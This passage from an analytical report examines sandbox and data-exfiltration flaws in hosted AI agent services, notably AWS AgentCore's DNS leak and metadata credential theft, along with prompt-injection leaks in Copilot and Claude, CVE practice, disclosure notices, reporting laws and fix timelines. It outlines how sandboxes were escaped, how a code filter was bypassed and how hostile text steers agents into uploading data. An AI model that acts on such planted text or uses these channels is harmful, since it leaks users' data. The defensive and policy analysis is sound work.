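By the time BeyondTrust published, AWS's position was that its "services and infrastructure are operating as expected". Sandbox mode needed DNS to work with S3, and customers who wanted complete control over the network could choose VPC mode. This position is reasonable in principle, because a cloud provider sells services with different levels of restriction and can't treat every limitation of a convenient option as a defect. Customers also decide which permissions to give the interpreter. They can create one without a role, the set of permissions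 it uses to call other AWS services, which leaves no role credentials for an attacker to steal.

The researchers relied on AWS's published promise of "complete isolation". Customers could not inspect AWS's design, and the wording left little room for interpretation. The promise also affected how much customers put at risk. Unit 42 says users often attach powerful roles to sandboxed interpreters, with permissions they would never give an interpreter in Public mode. A published promise of isolation is a fairly explicit security policy, so breaking it meets the ISO definition of a vulnerability.

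AWS's actions also weaken its case. It deployed a fix, promised a more robust replacement and gave the leak a high severity score, which companies don't usually do for a feature that works as intended. The engineers may well have known from the start that DNS was open, but the service still didn't do what AWS had told customers it did.

The stricter mode did not close the leak by itself either. In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, Gebala describes running the same test script in all three modes on 26 April 2026. In VPC mode, the interpreter could still look up google.com until he added a DNS firewall, much as Mikhalev had found in his own private network.

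This makes some of the advice from March incomplete. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo urged administrators to move critical work from Sandbox to VPC mode immediately. A customer who did only that would still have had the same leak, despite considerable work. AWS did say in its statement that VPC mode offers control over DNS, but customers had to set up that control themselves.

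### What new documentation can repair

AWS replaced "complete isolation" with "limited external network access". For a time, the developer guide also stated that the interpreter could perform DNS resolution. These changes corrected a false promise, so customers choosing a mode in January 2026 could make a better decision than those who chose the previous October.

The new text did not protect interpreters that were already running. A customer who had set one up in October had no reason to reread the page, which did not show whether attackers had stolen data in the meantime. The edit also shifted the work from AWS, which could close the leak once for everyone, to its customers. Each customer who followed the advice had to build a private network, configure a DNS firewall and move a working agent.

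The new wording was also hard to interpret. A specialist who reads that a sandbox can perform DNS resolution will think of data exfiltration, but many developers will conclude only that hostnames work. A useful warning would have said that code in the sandbox could send data to any outside party through DNS lookups.

As of July 2026, the console instructions in AWS's *Creating an AgentCore Code Interpreter* omitted VPC mode, the safer choice, and listed only Sandbox and Public network. AWS's *Resource management* described all three modes.

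Documenting a behaviour instead of changing it is more defensible when a vendor can't restrict it without breaking legitimate work. After the April repair, Sonrai Security's *Global S3* showed that code in Sandbox mode could still read from and write to other organisations' S3 storage if the owners allowed it. An attacker can grant this access to their own storage, and Sonrai's researcher, Nigel Sood, used it to build another remote shell. He did not call it a vulnerability. AWS had documented access to S3, it can't know which storage each customer needs, and new limits could break existing systems.

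But the leak is just as useful to a thief, and a warning is a poor long-term solution. AWS could leave existing interpreters unchanged and limit new ones to storage in the customer's own account, with an option to add other locations. Some new customers would get unexplained errors until they found that option. AWS accepted a similar trade-off when it changed AgentCore's metadata service.

### The metadata service and customer misconfiguration

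Each AgentCore session runs in a small virtual machine. Code inside the machine gets temporary credentials for the customer's chosen role from a metadata service at an internal address. It can use them to open stored files or call any other AWS services the role allows.

Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* reported a problem with this arrangement before Unit 42 did. Code in the sandbox could read the credentials, and anyone who extracted them could use them elsewhere, where the sandbox's network limits didn't apply. AWS rejected code containing certain text associated with the metadata service, but Sonrai easily bypassed this filter by splitting up the text.

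AWS replied that access to the service was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for limiting their roles. It then published *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which warns that any code in the virtual machine can read the credentials in any network mode.

AWS was partly right. The interpreter is meant to run arbitrary code that uses S3, so it needs credentials, and customers should follow least privilege when choosing its role. But BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's own starter toolkit could read every S3 bucket and stored secret in the account and had full access to its DynamoDB databases. AWS can hardly blame customers for misconfiguration when they used its own example. A safer default role would have reduced the damage without changing how the metadata service worked.

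Unit 42's finding was in another part of AgentCore, called Runtime, which hosts the customer's agent application. Runtime's metadata service returned credentials in response to a simple request, without first requiring a session token. Server-side request forgery is a common web flaw that lets an attacker make a server fetch an address the attacker chooses. If the application had this flaw, an attacker could make the agent fetch its own credentials and return them.

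A newer version of the service requires the caller to get a token with a different type of request, then include it when asking for credentials. Simple request forgery usually can't do both, but hostile code in the Code Interpreter can. The token therefore gives little protection there, and Unit 42 did not consider the lack of a token requirement a vulnerability in that case.

AWS treated this finding much more seriously than Sonrai's. From 14 February 2026, all newly deployed agents accept only requests with a token, as do new code interpreters and browsers in accounts that had never used these virtual machines. In accounts that had used them, code interpreters and browsers accept requests with or without a token by default. Owners of older agents can block requests without a token through a new API.

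This gradual change avoids breaking software that still uses the old method. It also leaves the oldest agents exposed until their owners act, and those may well be the agents nobody maintains. Customers of a hosted platform usually receive fixes automatically, but here some had to make changes themselves.

Unit 42 also reported the log-upload address that had led it to the DNS leak. AWS called this expected behaviour, which was accurate in this case because the address allowed uploads to one location in AWS's own storage and the account details it revealed did not belong to customers. In response to Unit 42's report, AWS changed its wording on the DNS leak, set new defaults for the metadata service and left the log address as it was. A triage team that gives a whole report one label can easily overlook a serious finding reported alongside a harmless one.

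### One leak, two scores

BeyondTrust's September report had a CVSS score of 8.1. On 30 December AWS scored the leak at 7.5, although the evidence had become stronger since September. BeyondTrust did not publish the metric values behind either score, but the CVSS arithmetic shows how two competent people could arrive at these numbers.

A CVSS version 3 score is the sum of two numbers, one for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and one for its impact, rounded up to the next tenth. The table assumes that the attack is simple, comes over the network and requires no account, and that it doesn't affect the service's availability or cause damage outside the component that contains the flaw.

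| | Attacker can read all the data (impact 3.60) | Attacker can read and alter all the data (impact 5.18) |
|---|---|---|
| Victim has to do something first (exploitability 2.84) | 6.5, medium | 8.1, high |
| Victim does not have to do anything (exploitability 3.89) | 7.5, high | 9.1, critical |

Someone could choose 8.1 by assuming that an employee uploads a malicious spreadsheet and the attacker then runs commands with the interpreter's role. A score of 7.5 could come from assuming that an agent processes incoming files automatically and counting only data theft. This is only a possible reconstruction, because other combinations produce the same scores.

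Each choice depends partly on the customer. An attacker can't alter anything in S3 with a read-only role, but can do much more with the role in AWS's starter toolkit. The scorer also has to decide whether the attack crosses from one security authority to another, which CVSS calls a change of scope. Treating the sandbox boundary as a crossing of this kind would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6. A vendor that considers the lookups intended is unlikely to do so.

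The difference between 8.1 and 7.5 matters little in practice, since both scores are high. AWS issued its score a week after deciding not to repair the service, which is more revealing. A vendor should publish each score with the assumptions behind it, so that customers can replace any that don't fit their own systems.

### Containment, rollback and repair

Containment means reducing the danger while engineers prepare a permanent fix. A vendor can switch off a feature, remove a destination from the permitted list or restrict the accounts most at risk. OpenAI contained the shared-repository leak by taking the repository out of service. Cutting off S3 access would have been harder for AWS, because customers used Sandbox mode partly for that access.

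AWS could instead have applied the restriction in stages. If its resolver logs identified the interpreter behind each query, AWS could have first restricted the interpreters that had looked up only AWS names. It could then have warned the remaining customers and given them a date for the change. This approach takes longer to organise than a single change and leaves some customers exposed, but it makes a complete rollback less likely.

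A vendor is sometimes right to roll back a fix, such as when it stops thousands of agents from working. But a rollback reopens the leak, so the vendor should treat it as a new incident, contain the leak again and set a date for the replacement fix. AWS told BeyondTrust about the rollback 16 days after deploying the fix, without specifying when it had reversed the change, and cancelled the replacement five weeks later.

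A good repair also covers similar faults elsewhere in the product. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code, its coding agent, that let a malicious project run code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. The flaws involved different inputs, but Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before it processed the project's settings. An engineer who recognised this pattern in the first report could have searched for the others.

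AWS had similar trouble with software that customers download to build agents on AgentCore. In June, AWS (2026) announced that a function for installing packages relied on an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. Five weeks later, AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) described another flaw in how the same function handled package names.

### Retesting

The vendor should first repeat the original attack, then look for variants. In Gebala's test, a good example of the first step, google.com and github.com no longer resolved in Sandbox mode. The same script could still look up outside names in Public mode and in VPC mode without a firewall, so a fault in the test probably didn't cause the failures. Names of AWS services still resolved in Sandbox mode, but of those he tried, only S3 accepted a connection.

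After confirming that AWS had closed the DNS leak, Sood tried the remaining permitted service and found the S3 channel. A tester who only repeated BeyondTrust's attack would have reported that the fix was complete. Anthropic's proxy needs the same kind of testing. It runs inside the virtual machine, so testers should check whether code with full control of that machine can bypass it.

It is unclear exactly when AWS fixed Sandbox mode. BeyondTrust gives the date as 15 April, while Gebala thought AWS had fixed it before Unit 42 published on 7 April. BeyondTrust's date is more credible because it had been in direct contact with AWS, and Gebala's test came too late to show which date is right.

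Gebala wondered whether Unit 42 had actually tested what is now Public mode, since Unit 42's results no longer matched Sandbox mode. BeyondTrust's independent finding and AWS's statement about DNS make that very unlikely. His confusion is understandable, though, because accurate research can soon look mistaken when a vendor changes a live service without a dated notice.

### Searching for earlier use

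Fixing a flaw does not show whether anyone used it before the researcher reported it. The vendor needs its logs to find out, and should preserve them on the day the report arrives because many systems delete old records automatically. If the vendor later announces that it found no sign of misuse, it should specify which records it searched and how far back they went.

AWS ran the resolver that forwarded AgentCore's lookups. If AWS kept the queried names, it could have searched them for signs of tunnelling. Neither BeyondTrust nor Unit 42 mentions such a search.

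BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* explains that CloudTrail, AWS's record of activity in a customer's account, logs the creation of a code interpreter by default but not its later use. Customers can turn on logging of each use, but those entries omit the code that ran. Recording the code requires a separate setting, and customers who had not enabled it before an attack could not later read what the attacker had submitted.

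Sonrai Security points out that when a thief uses stolen credentials, CloudTrail attributes the thief's actions to the interpreter, so those actions can blend in with its normal file reads and writes.

Misuse of the Claude upload path is hard to find for a similar reason. Anthropic notes that when hostile text steers an agent into sending data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. With Cowork, which runs on the user's computer, Anthropic's servers received an ordinary upload with a valid key.

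The claude.ai sandbox runs on Anthropic's own infrastructure, so a search there was probably more practical. Engineers could look for sandbox uploads that used a key belonging to someone other than the signed-in user. Few people would have a legitimate reason to do that, so the list might be short enough to check by hand.

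## Vulnerability identifiers, customer notices and legal duties

The law often does not require a hosted vendor to tell anyone about a flaw it has repaired. Most reporting duties begin only when an attacker has used the flaw or somebody has gained access to personal data. Until then, the vendor decides whether to publish a CVE, write to its customers or say nothing, and practice varies widely.

### CVEs for services that customers cannot patch

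The CVE rules used to exclude most cloud flaws. Dark Reading explained that a numbering authority could assign a CVE number to a flaw in its own hosted service but not to one in someone else's. Amazon was not a numbering authority at the time, so flaws in AWS did not get numbers. New rules removed this restriction in 2024.

Under the CVE Program's current rules, which took effect on 25 August 2026, a vendor should publish and number seriously harmful flaws but doesn't have to. If a flaw is already public and the vendor refuses to number it or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root decides whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root decides that one does, it must have another authority assign the number.

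The August revision also helps researchers who don't want to accept a bounty programme's secrecy terms. An authority must now offer a way to request a CVE without conditions that would obstruct the CVE's publication, or it loses the right to decide first. Under another rule, getting past an inherently imperfect detector is not normally a vulnerability. An email that gets past a prompt-injection classifier may therefore not qualify by itself, but a network path that lets the data out should.

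Microsoft was early to assign CVEs to flaws that need no customer action. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), it promised CVEs for all critical flaws in its cloud services. Google Cloud made a similar promise later that year, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. AWS says it uses security bulletins and CVEs for flaws with "actual or potential customer impact". But The Stack quotes a narrower purpose, to "support customers in addressing valid security vulnerabilities", which fits poorly with flaws that customers can't address. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have made a commitment like Microsoft's for ChatGPT or Claude.

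The results differ accordingly:

| Flaw | Type of software | CVE |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hosted | CVE-2025-32711 |
| Copilot leak that TechRadar reported in August 2026 | Hosted | CVE-2026-24301 |
| Repository takeover in Google's BigQuery, Dataform and Colab Enterprise | Hosted | CVE-2026-14934 |
| DNS leak in AWS's AgentCore | Hosted | None known |
| DNS leak in ChatGPT | Hosted | None known |
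| File uploads to an attacker's account from Claude's sandbox | Hosted | None known |
| Unenforced network limits in Anthropic's sandbox software | Downloaded | CVE-2025-66479 |
| Package installation in AWS's AgentCore development software | Downloaded | CVE-2026-16796 |

AWS and Anthropic both have CVEs for software that customers download, so the gap in CVE coverage is in their hosted services. The missing CVE for the AgentCore leak is the hardest to explain. AWS scored the leak at 7.5, and a leak of customers' data surely has potential customer impact. AWS presumably considered the lookups intended behaviour and so saw no vulnerability that needed a CVE. That position would be harder to defend under the current rules, which recommend treating a default setting as a vulnerability if it causes surprising or poorly documented security behaviour.

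Microsoft's and Google's promises cover only critical flaws, so they don't cover a flaw with a score of 7.5, which is rated high. Google has gone beyond its promise at least once, with CVE-2026-4644, a high-severity flaw that could let an attacker take over a customer's cloud project.

### Are these CVEs worth issuing?

*Microsoft is beginning to add CVEs to address security flaws*, a post on a vulnerability-management blog, raises the obvious objection that a CVE does little good once a vendor has fixed a hosted customer database for everyone. Security teams have to sort through every new CVE, and many companies require someone to record a decision on each one, which wastes that person's time if the only entry is "no action".

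Filters remove most of this burden. Microsoft added a column to its update guide showing whether customers have to act, and the CVE Program has an "exclusively-hosted-service" tag. The program's rules define the tag only by where the product runs, although Microsoft and SecurityWeek describe it as a sign that customers don't need to act. A flaw in a hosted service can still require customers to act, as when AWS left owners to block tokenless requests on their older agents. A company that automatically discards every tagged record could miss such a case.

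CVE identifiers are useful later, when a buyer comparing two platforms wants to look up how often each has leaked data between tenants, or a researcher who finds a way around a fix wants to cite the earlier flaw. The CVE rules also allow a new identifier for what an incomplete fix leaves open, which makes repeated failures visible.

Without an official record, the AgentCore leak was described inaccurately and classified inconsistently. The OECD's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS*, an automated entry in a public incident database, describes the leak as unpatched, although AWS closed it in April 2026. The database's software classified three news reports about the leak as an "incident", meaning that harm has occurred, and two as a "hazard", meaning that harm could occur. None of the five reports described a real victim. With a CVE record,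 the database could have used a single description that AWS could correct in one place.

Microsoft assigns identifiers to critical flaws in its cloud services, so it will look worse in a simple count than a vendor that assigns none. A buyer should therefore treat a lack of identifiers as missing information, especially if researchers have published flaws in the service.

On balance, vendors should issue CVE numbers for flaws in hosted services. The numbers are easy to sort with a filter, and customers can't reconstruct a hosted service's history themselves. But a CVE record identifies a flaw and may not help customers find out whether it affected them, so they also need a proper notice.

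### What a useful notice contains

TechBriefly (2025) reported four Microsoft cloud flaws whose advisories all stated, "There is no action for users of this service to take." This is true of the repair but does not address data that may already have left the service. Security Point Break (2026) made a similar point about eight critical cloud CVEs that Microsoft published in May 2026. Microsoft had patched the platform, but customers still had to consider which data and permissions they had exposed to the service.

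A customer needs a notice to give:

- the dates when the flaw became usable, when the vendor learned of it and when the repair was complete
- the features and settings affected
- the data an attacker could have read or changed
- any evidence that someone used the flaw, with the logs searched and the period they cover
- what the customer should do, including any checks of its own records

Two notices from Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* can be checked against this list. CVE-2026-14934 let an attacker take over another tenant's code repository. CVE-2026-93327 let a signed-in user run code in Application Integration, a service that connects business software.

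| Item | CVE-2026-14934 | CVE-2026-93327 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of exposure | Missing | Missing |
| Date of repair | Missing; Google says only that mitigations are in place | 11 September 2026 |
| Affected features | Names the three products and the step at risk | Names the product and the task at fault |
| Data reachable | Partial: another tenant's repository | Missing; the notice doesn't explain what the code could reach |
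| Evidence of use | Missing | Missing |
| Customer action | None required | None required |

Both notices describe the fault clearly but give little information about its consequences. The attack in the first notice had to happen while someone was creating a repository. A customer could therefore check the repositories it created while the flaw was open, but Google doesn't give those dates. The second notice is better because it gives the date of the repair, but it omits when the flaw began, and customers need to respond differently to a flaw that was open for a week than to one that was open for three years.

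Late notices make it harder for customers to check their logs. vuln.today, a site that collects CVE records, lists a critical flaw in Google's BigQuery Data Transfer Service under 26 August 2026. The flaw affected versions before 1 May, nearly four months earlier. By then, a customer that keeps logs for 90 days would have had no records from before the repair.

A better notice can be short. A vendor of an email assistant might write: "Between 3 March and 19 June, hidden text in an email could make the assistant send passages from a connected mailbox to an outside server. Our records of outgoing requests start on 20 April. We searched them and found no requests of this type from your account. We can't check the first 48 days. Please review which mailboxes were connected then." The customer can act on this notice even though the vendor has found no theft.

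### "No evidence of exploitation"

The hypothetical vendor could truthfully have written that it had "no evidence of exploitation" without disclosing that it had no records for 48 of the 108 days. The phrase is reassuring only if the vendor's logs would have shown an attack.

For a DNS leak, the vendor needs the domain names that its resolver looked up for each sandbox. For an image leak, it needs the addresses that the chat interface requested. If the request went through an approved relay such as Bing, a log of hostnames would show only ordinary traffic to Bing. The vendor also needs to separate malicious requests from legitimate ones, and may miss an attacker who used a different method from the published one.

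Similar phrases can mean much less. vuln.today's entry on a flaw in Vertex AI Search for Commerce, a Google product for online shops, includes the phrase "no public exploit". The flaw let an attacker who knew another customer's project number read and alter the files that customer was importing. The phrase means only that nobody is known to have published a working attack, which a thief would have no reason to do.

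Customers should read "no evidence of exploitation" as "we don't know" unless the vendor names the logs it searched, the dates they cover and the pattern it looked for. This is especially true if the flaw was open for longer than the vendor usually keeps its logs.

### Flaw, exploitation and breach

The legal duties are easier to understand when vulnerabilities, exploited vulnerabilities and personal data breaches are treated as separate events. A vulnerability is exploited only when an attacker uses it. A personal data breach is a security failure in which personal data is lost, altered, disclosed or accessed without authority. It can happen without any software flaw, as when an employee emails a file to the wrong person.

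BeyondTrust's test of AgentCore involved a vulnerability but no personal data breach, because BeyondTrust used its own account and invented records. If a criminal had used the same leak to take a customer's source code, that would not necessarily have been a personal data breach either. It would have been one if the stolen files had included a list of patients.

A researcher can also cause a breach without malicious intent. Cathedral reached business contacts and basic account records in Anthropic's systems. If any of this data was about people in the EU, privacy law could have required a notice, whatever Cathedral intended.

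### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security requirements for hardware and software products. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws since 11 September 2026. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) explains that this duty begins when a manufacturer learns of "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used the flaw without the system owner's permission. Manufacturers must also report severe incidents affecting a product's security.

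The manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware of an exploited flaw or severe incident. According to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due a month after the 72-hour notification. ENISA's platform passes each report to national response teams. These reports are not public, but the Act separately requires the manufacturer to inform affected users.

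Whether the EU Cyber Resilience Act covers a hosted AI platform depends partly on how people access it. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of European Commission guidance, an app that a user installs on a phone is a product under the Act, while a web application used only through a browser normally is not. But a product also includes its "remote data processing", which Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes as processing done elsewhere that the product needs for one of its functions and that the manufacturer designed or is responsible for.

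ChatGPT has phone and desktop apps that are useless without OpenAI's servers, so an exploited flaw in those servers would probably fall under the Act if it affected the apps. A similar assistant offered only as a website would probably not be covered. The distinction is odd for users, whose data is on the same type of server in both cases. The guidance is not binding, so a court could decide differently.

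Even for a covered product, the Act would not have required reports of most leaks that researchers have demonstrated, because researchers' attacks on their own accounts are not evidence of malicious use. The reporting duty is also limited for shared components, such as the image library behind Hacktron's attack. Addleshaw Goddard notes that a manufacturer has to report an exploited flaw in someone else's component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. The manufacturer must still handle the flaw and, in most cases, tell the component's maintainer.

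### Other reporting duties in the EU and US

Several other laws can apply to the same event. The table gives the main duties in force in December 2026:

| Law | Who reports, and what triggers it | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRA | Manufacturers: an exploited flaw or severe incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | National response team and ENISA; affected users |
| NIS2 | Operators of important services, including cloud providers: a significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report after a month | National response team or authority; affected customers where appropriate |
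| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms: a major technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware; two later reports | Financial supervisor; clients whose financial interests it affects |
| GDPR | Whoever controls the data: a personal data breach, unless risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Data protection authority; the people affected, without undue delay, if the risk is high |
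| EU AI Act | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models: a serious incident | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| US securities rules | Listed companies: a material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after judging it material | The public, through a filing |
| California breach law | Businesses holding residents' data: theft of certain unencrypted personal details | 30 days after discovery | The residents; also the attorney general if there are more than 500 |
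| HIPAA (US health privacy) | Health providers and insurers: a breach of unsecured health data | Without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days | Patients and the federal health department |

NIS2 is a directive, so each EU country implements it through its own law. Under an EU regulation, an incident at a cloud provider is significant if a suspected malicious act has compromised the confidentiality of customers' data. Data theft through a leaking sandbox could qualify even if it affected few customers.

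DORA and the GDPR often make the customer primarily responsible for reporting incidents to the authorities. For example, a company that uses an AI assistant to process its clients' emails is usually the "controller" of that data under the GDPR, and the AI vendor is its "processor". The vendor must tell the company about a breach without undue delay, and the company then assesses the risk and notifies the authority. Contracts can set a firmer deadline for the vendor.

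Suppose a vendor confirms at 10:00 on Monday that an attacker read emails belonging to a bank's clients. If the CRA covers the vendor's assistant, the vendor's first warning is due by 10:00 on Tuesday. The vendor tells the bank at noon on Tuesday, so the bank has 72 hours, until noon on Friday, to report the breach under the GDPR. If the bank classifies the incident as major at 16:00 on Tuesday, its first report under DORA is due by 20:00 that day.

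The AI Act is less likely to require a report of an ordinary leak. It defines a serious incident as one that causes death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, or breaches laws protecting fundamental rights. A large theft of private conversations might meet the last condition. A code of practice under the Act gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, such as the theft of its weights.

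The Act also has a reporting rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Reports are normally due within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and major disruptions. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, so a provider has to check which date applies to its system.

Every US state has its own breach law rather than there being a single national one, and the types of data covered and the deadlines differ. California also requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to its emergency services office within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition concerns catastrophic harm and loss of control, so a leak of users' files would rarely qualify.

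These laws do not ensure that customers learn of every serious leak. The figure stolen in the packaging supplier's attack, a company's highest acceptable price, was not personal data, so the GDPR and state breach laws would not require a notice. NIS2 might require the vendor to tell an authority, but the purchasing manager could still lose the negotiation without learning why.

Duties that start when a vendor becomes aware of an incident also favour vendors that keep poor records. Under EU guidance on the GDPR, which the CRA guidance follows, an organisation becomes aware when it is reasonably certain that an incident has happened. A vendor that deletes its logs after a week will seldom reach that certainty. The GDPR does require security suited to the risk, and an authority can penalise an organisation that neglects detection, but the authority must first learn that something went wrong.

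### The FTC's demands

A regulator can demand documents without waiting for a report. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, sent formal demands for documents to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Curi (2026) first reported the demands for Axios in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Her source said that each demand was more than 50 pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The demands covered documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies.

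OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

The demands are part of an investigation. They do not establish that either company broke the law, and they do not create a general duty to report flaws. But the FTC also requested marketing materials, which suggests it may compare what the companies promised with what happened. A vendor that advertises isolation and then quietly fixes a leak could have to hand over its internal records of that decision, even if it had no duty to report the leak at the time.

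## Judging whether a fix came fast enough

AWS took 226 days to permanently close the leak in AgentCore, while OpenAI took eight days to fix the shared-link flaw in ChatGPT. The comparison makes AWS look slow, which is mostly fair, but the number of days alone can mislead. A vendor can start counting late, stop counting at a repair that doesn't last, or leave out the months before anyone reported the flaw. A fair judgement needs several dates, and vendors seldom publish all of them.

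### Four intervals

| Interval | What it measures | Who usually knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction to fix | The whole exposure, including the time before anyone reported the flaw | The vendor, if it checks its old code and settings |
| Report to fix | How quickly the vendor acted once somebody told it | The vendor and the finder |
| Publication to fix | How long anyone could read about an attack that still worked | Everyone |
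| Fix to customer notice | How long customers stayed unaware after the repair | The vendor and the customers it told |

In each case, "fix" means a complete repair in production. If a vendor runs two versions of its website, the count stops when both are repaired. If the vendor repairs the flaw before anyone publishes it, the third interval is zero.

The introduction date is the hardest to find. An attack that combines several features becomes possible only when the vendor releases the last of them, and the team that released it may not know about the others. The ChatGPT shared-link attack needed previews, interactive graphs and permission to load scripts from YouTube. Only OpenAI could work out when all three were first live together.

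AgentCore is easier to judge because the service is new. AWS released a preview in July 2025, so the leak can't have exposed customers for more than about nine months.

The fourth interval is usually unknown too, because vendors seldom send customers a dated notice. The date of the finder's article is then the latest the flaw could have become public, although many customers will never read the article.

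### Dates for the main cases

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Published | Report to fix | State at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Copilot | January 2025 | Before publication | June 2025 | At most about 5 months | Fixed |
| DNS leak, AgentCore | 1 September 2025 | 15 April 2026 | 16 March 2026 | 226 days | Open for another 30 days |
| DNS leak, ChatGPT | Not stated | 20 February 2026 | 30 March 2026 | Unknown | Fixed 38 days earlier |
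| ChatMate, Copilot | Found in February 2026 | By mid-March 2026 | After the fix | At most about 6 weeks | Fixed |
| Shared repository, ChatGPT | Not stated | Before publication | 8 September 2026 | Unknown | Fixed |
| Certificate bypass, Vercel | Not stated | No date given | 12 October 2026 | Unknown | Open |
| Shared-link takeover, ChatGPT | 18 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 | 28 October 2026 | 8 days | Fixed 2 days earlier |
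| Lockdown Mode bypass, ChatGPT | Not stated | 18 September 2026 | By 5 November 2026 | Unknown | Fixed up to 48 days earlier |
| ReLeak code interpreter, Copilot | Not stated | 17 September 2026 | 3 December 2026 | Unknown | Fixed 77 days earlier |
| ReLeak generated file, Copilot | Not stated | 11 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | Unknown | Fixed 22 days earlier |
| ReLeak image, Copilot | Summer 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | About 2 to 5½ months | Fixed 18 days earlier |

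The date for the shared repository comes from Check Point Research's list of publications. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) confirms the three Copilot repair dates.

Only two of the eleven rows have exact dates for both the report and the repair. They are also the slowest and the fastest of the measured repairs, which may be why their dates were published. BeyondTrust had good reason to publish a full timeline because AWS had declined to fix the leak, and an eight-day repair reflects well on both the finder and the vendor. An average repair time calculated from this table would therefore be unreliable.

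The repair dates are easier to find, but they mostly show that finders waited to publish until the flaw was fixed. In nine of the eleven cases, the vendor had fixed the flaw before the details came out. This is good for customers, but it doesn't show that the vendor was quick, because the finder could have waited a week or a year.

The Vercel case can't be judged yet because Smalley's article does not give the date when AIR told Vercel about the flaw, which was still open when AIR published. Vercel deserves most of the criticism if it had three months' notice, but AIR published too early if it gave Vercel only one week for a repair that AIR described as very hard.

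### When to start counting

AgentCore's timeline is detailed enough to support almost any verdict:

| Count from | Count to | Days | Impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS acknowledges the impact, 22 October 2025 | First fix, 1 November | 10 | Fast |
| BeyondTrust publishes, 16 March 2026 | Lasting fix, 15 April | 30 | Acceptable |
| First report, 1 September 2025 | First fix, 1 November | 61 | Rather slow |
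| AWS says it has withdrawn the fix, 17 November | Lasting fix, 15 April | 149 | Slow |
| First report, 1 September | Lasting fix, 15 April | 226 | Very slow |

All five counts are arithmetically correct. The last one is the fairest, because BeyondTrust's first report already gave AWS the essential facts.

AWS deserves a little credit for the first fix, which protected customers for at most 16 days, from its release until AWS said it had been withdrawn. The leak was therefore open for at least 210 of the 226 days. A vendor that withdraws a fix should still count from the original report date. Otherwise, it could restart the count whenever a fix failed.

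OpenAI told Check Point Research that it had already identified the fault behind the ChatGPT DNS leak, so the repair time should not be counted from the report date, even if that date were published. Suppose, with invented dates, that OpenAI's engineers found the fault on 1 December, Check Point reported the leak on 10 February, and OpenAI fixed it on 20 February. OpenAI could then advertise a 10-day repair when it had taken 81 days. The real gap between discovery and report may have been only a day. A vendor should count from when anyone on its staff first recognised the fault, including while reviewing the results of an automated test.

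OpenAI's shared package repository raises a more serious question about the start date. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) reports that the channel was already gone when Check Point finished its write-up. However, Check Point told medianet that it had demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. If Check Point also reported the weakness then, OpenAI had a warning that it might have used to prevent a real attack. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether it did.

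The choice of start date makes less difference for the shared-link flaw. InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) says OpenAI confirmed the danger on 21 October, three days after the report, and raised its severity, with the repair following five days later. The figure to quote is still the full eight days, though knowing that triage took more than a third of that time could help the vendor be faster next time.

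The publication-to-fix interval can also be measured for the path that data takes out, instead of for one attack. Microsoft fixed Cato's image attack 18 days before Cato published it, so the interval for that attack is zero. But in June, Varonis had already described sending data out through Bing's image search. Attackers who read that article had between 138 and 167 days to try the same path with a different way in before Microsoft stopped Cato's version. Microsoft therefore fixed two attacks before their publication but left a published technique usable for about five months.

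### A simple model of the risk of waiting

A reported flaw becomes more dangerous with time because somebody else may find it. The simplest useful model assumes that other people discover the flaw independently at a steady average rate. At 5% a month, or one discovery every 20 months on average, the chance that at least one other person has found it after *m* months is:

1 − e^(−0.05*m*)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The chance is about 1% after eight days (*m* = 0.26) and about 31% after 226 days (*m* = 7.4).

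The 5% is an assumption, so it's worth trying others:

| Independent discoveries per month | After 8 days | After 61 days | After 226 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 2% | 7% |
| 5% | 1% | 10% | 31% |
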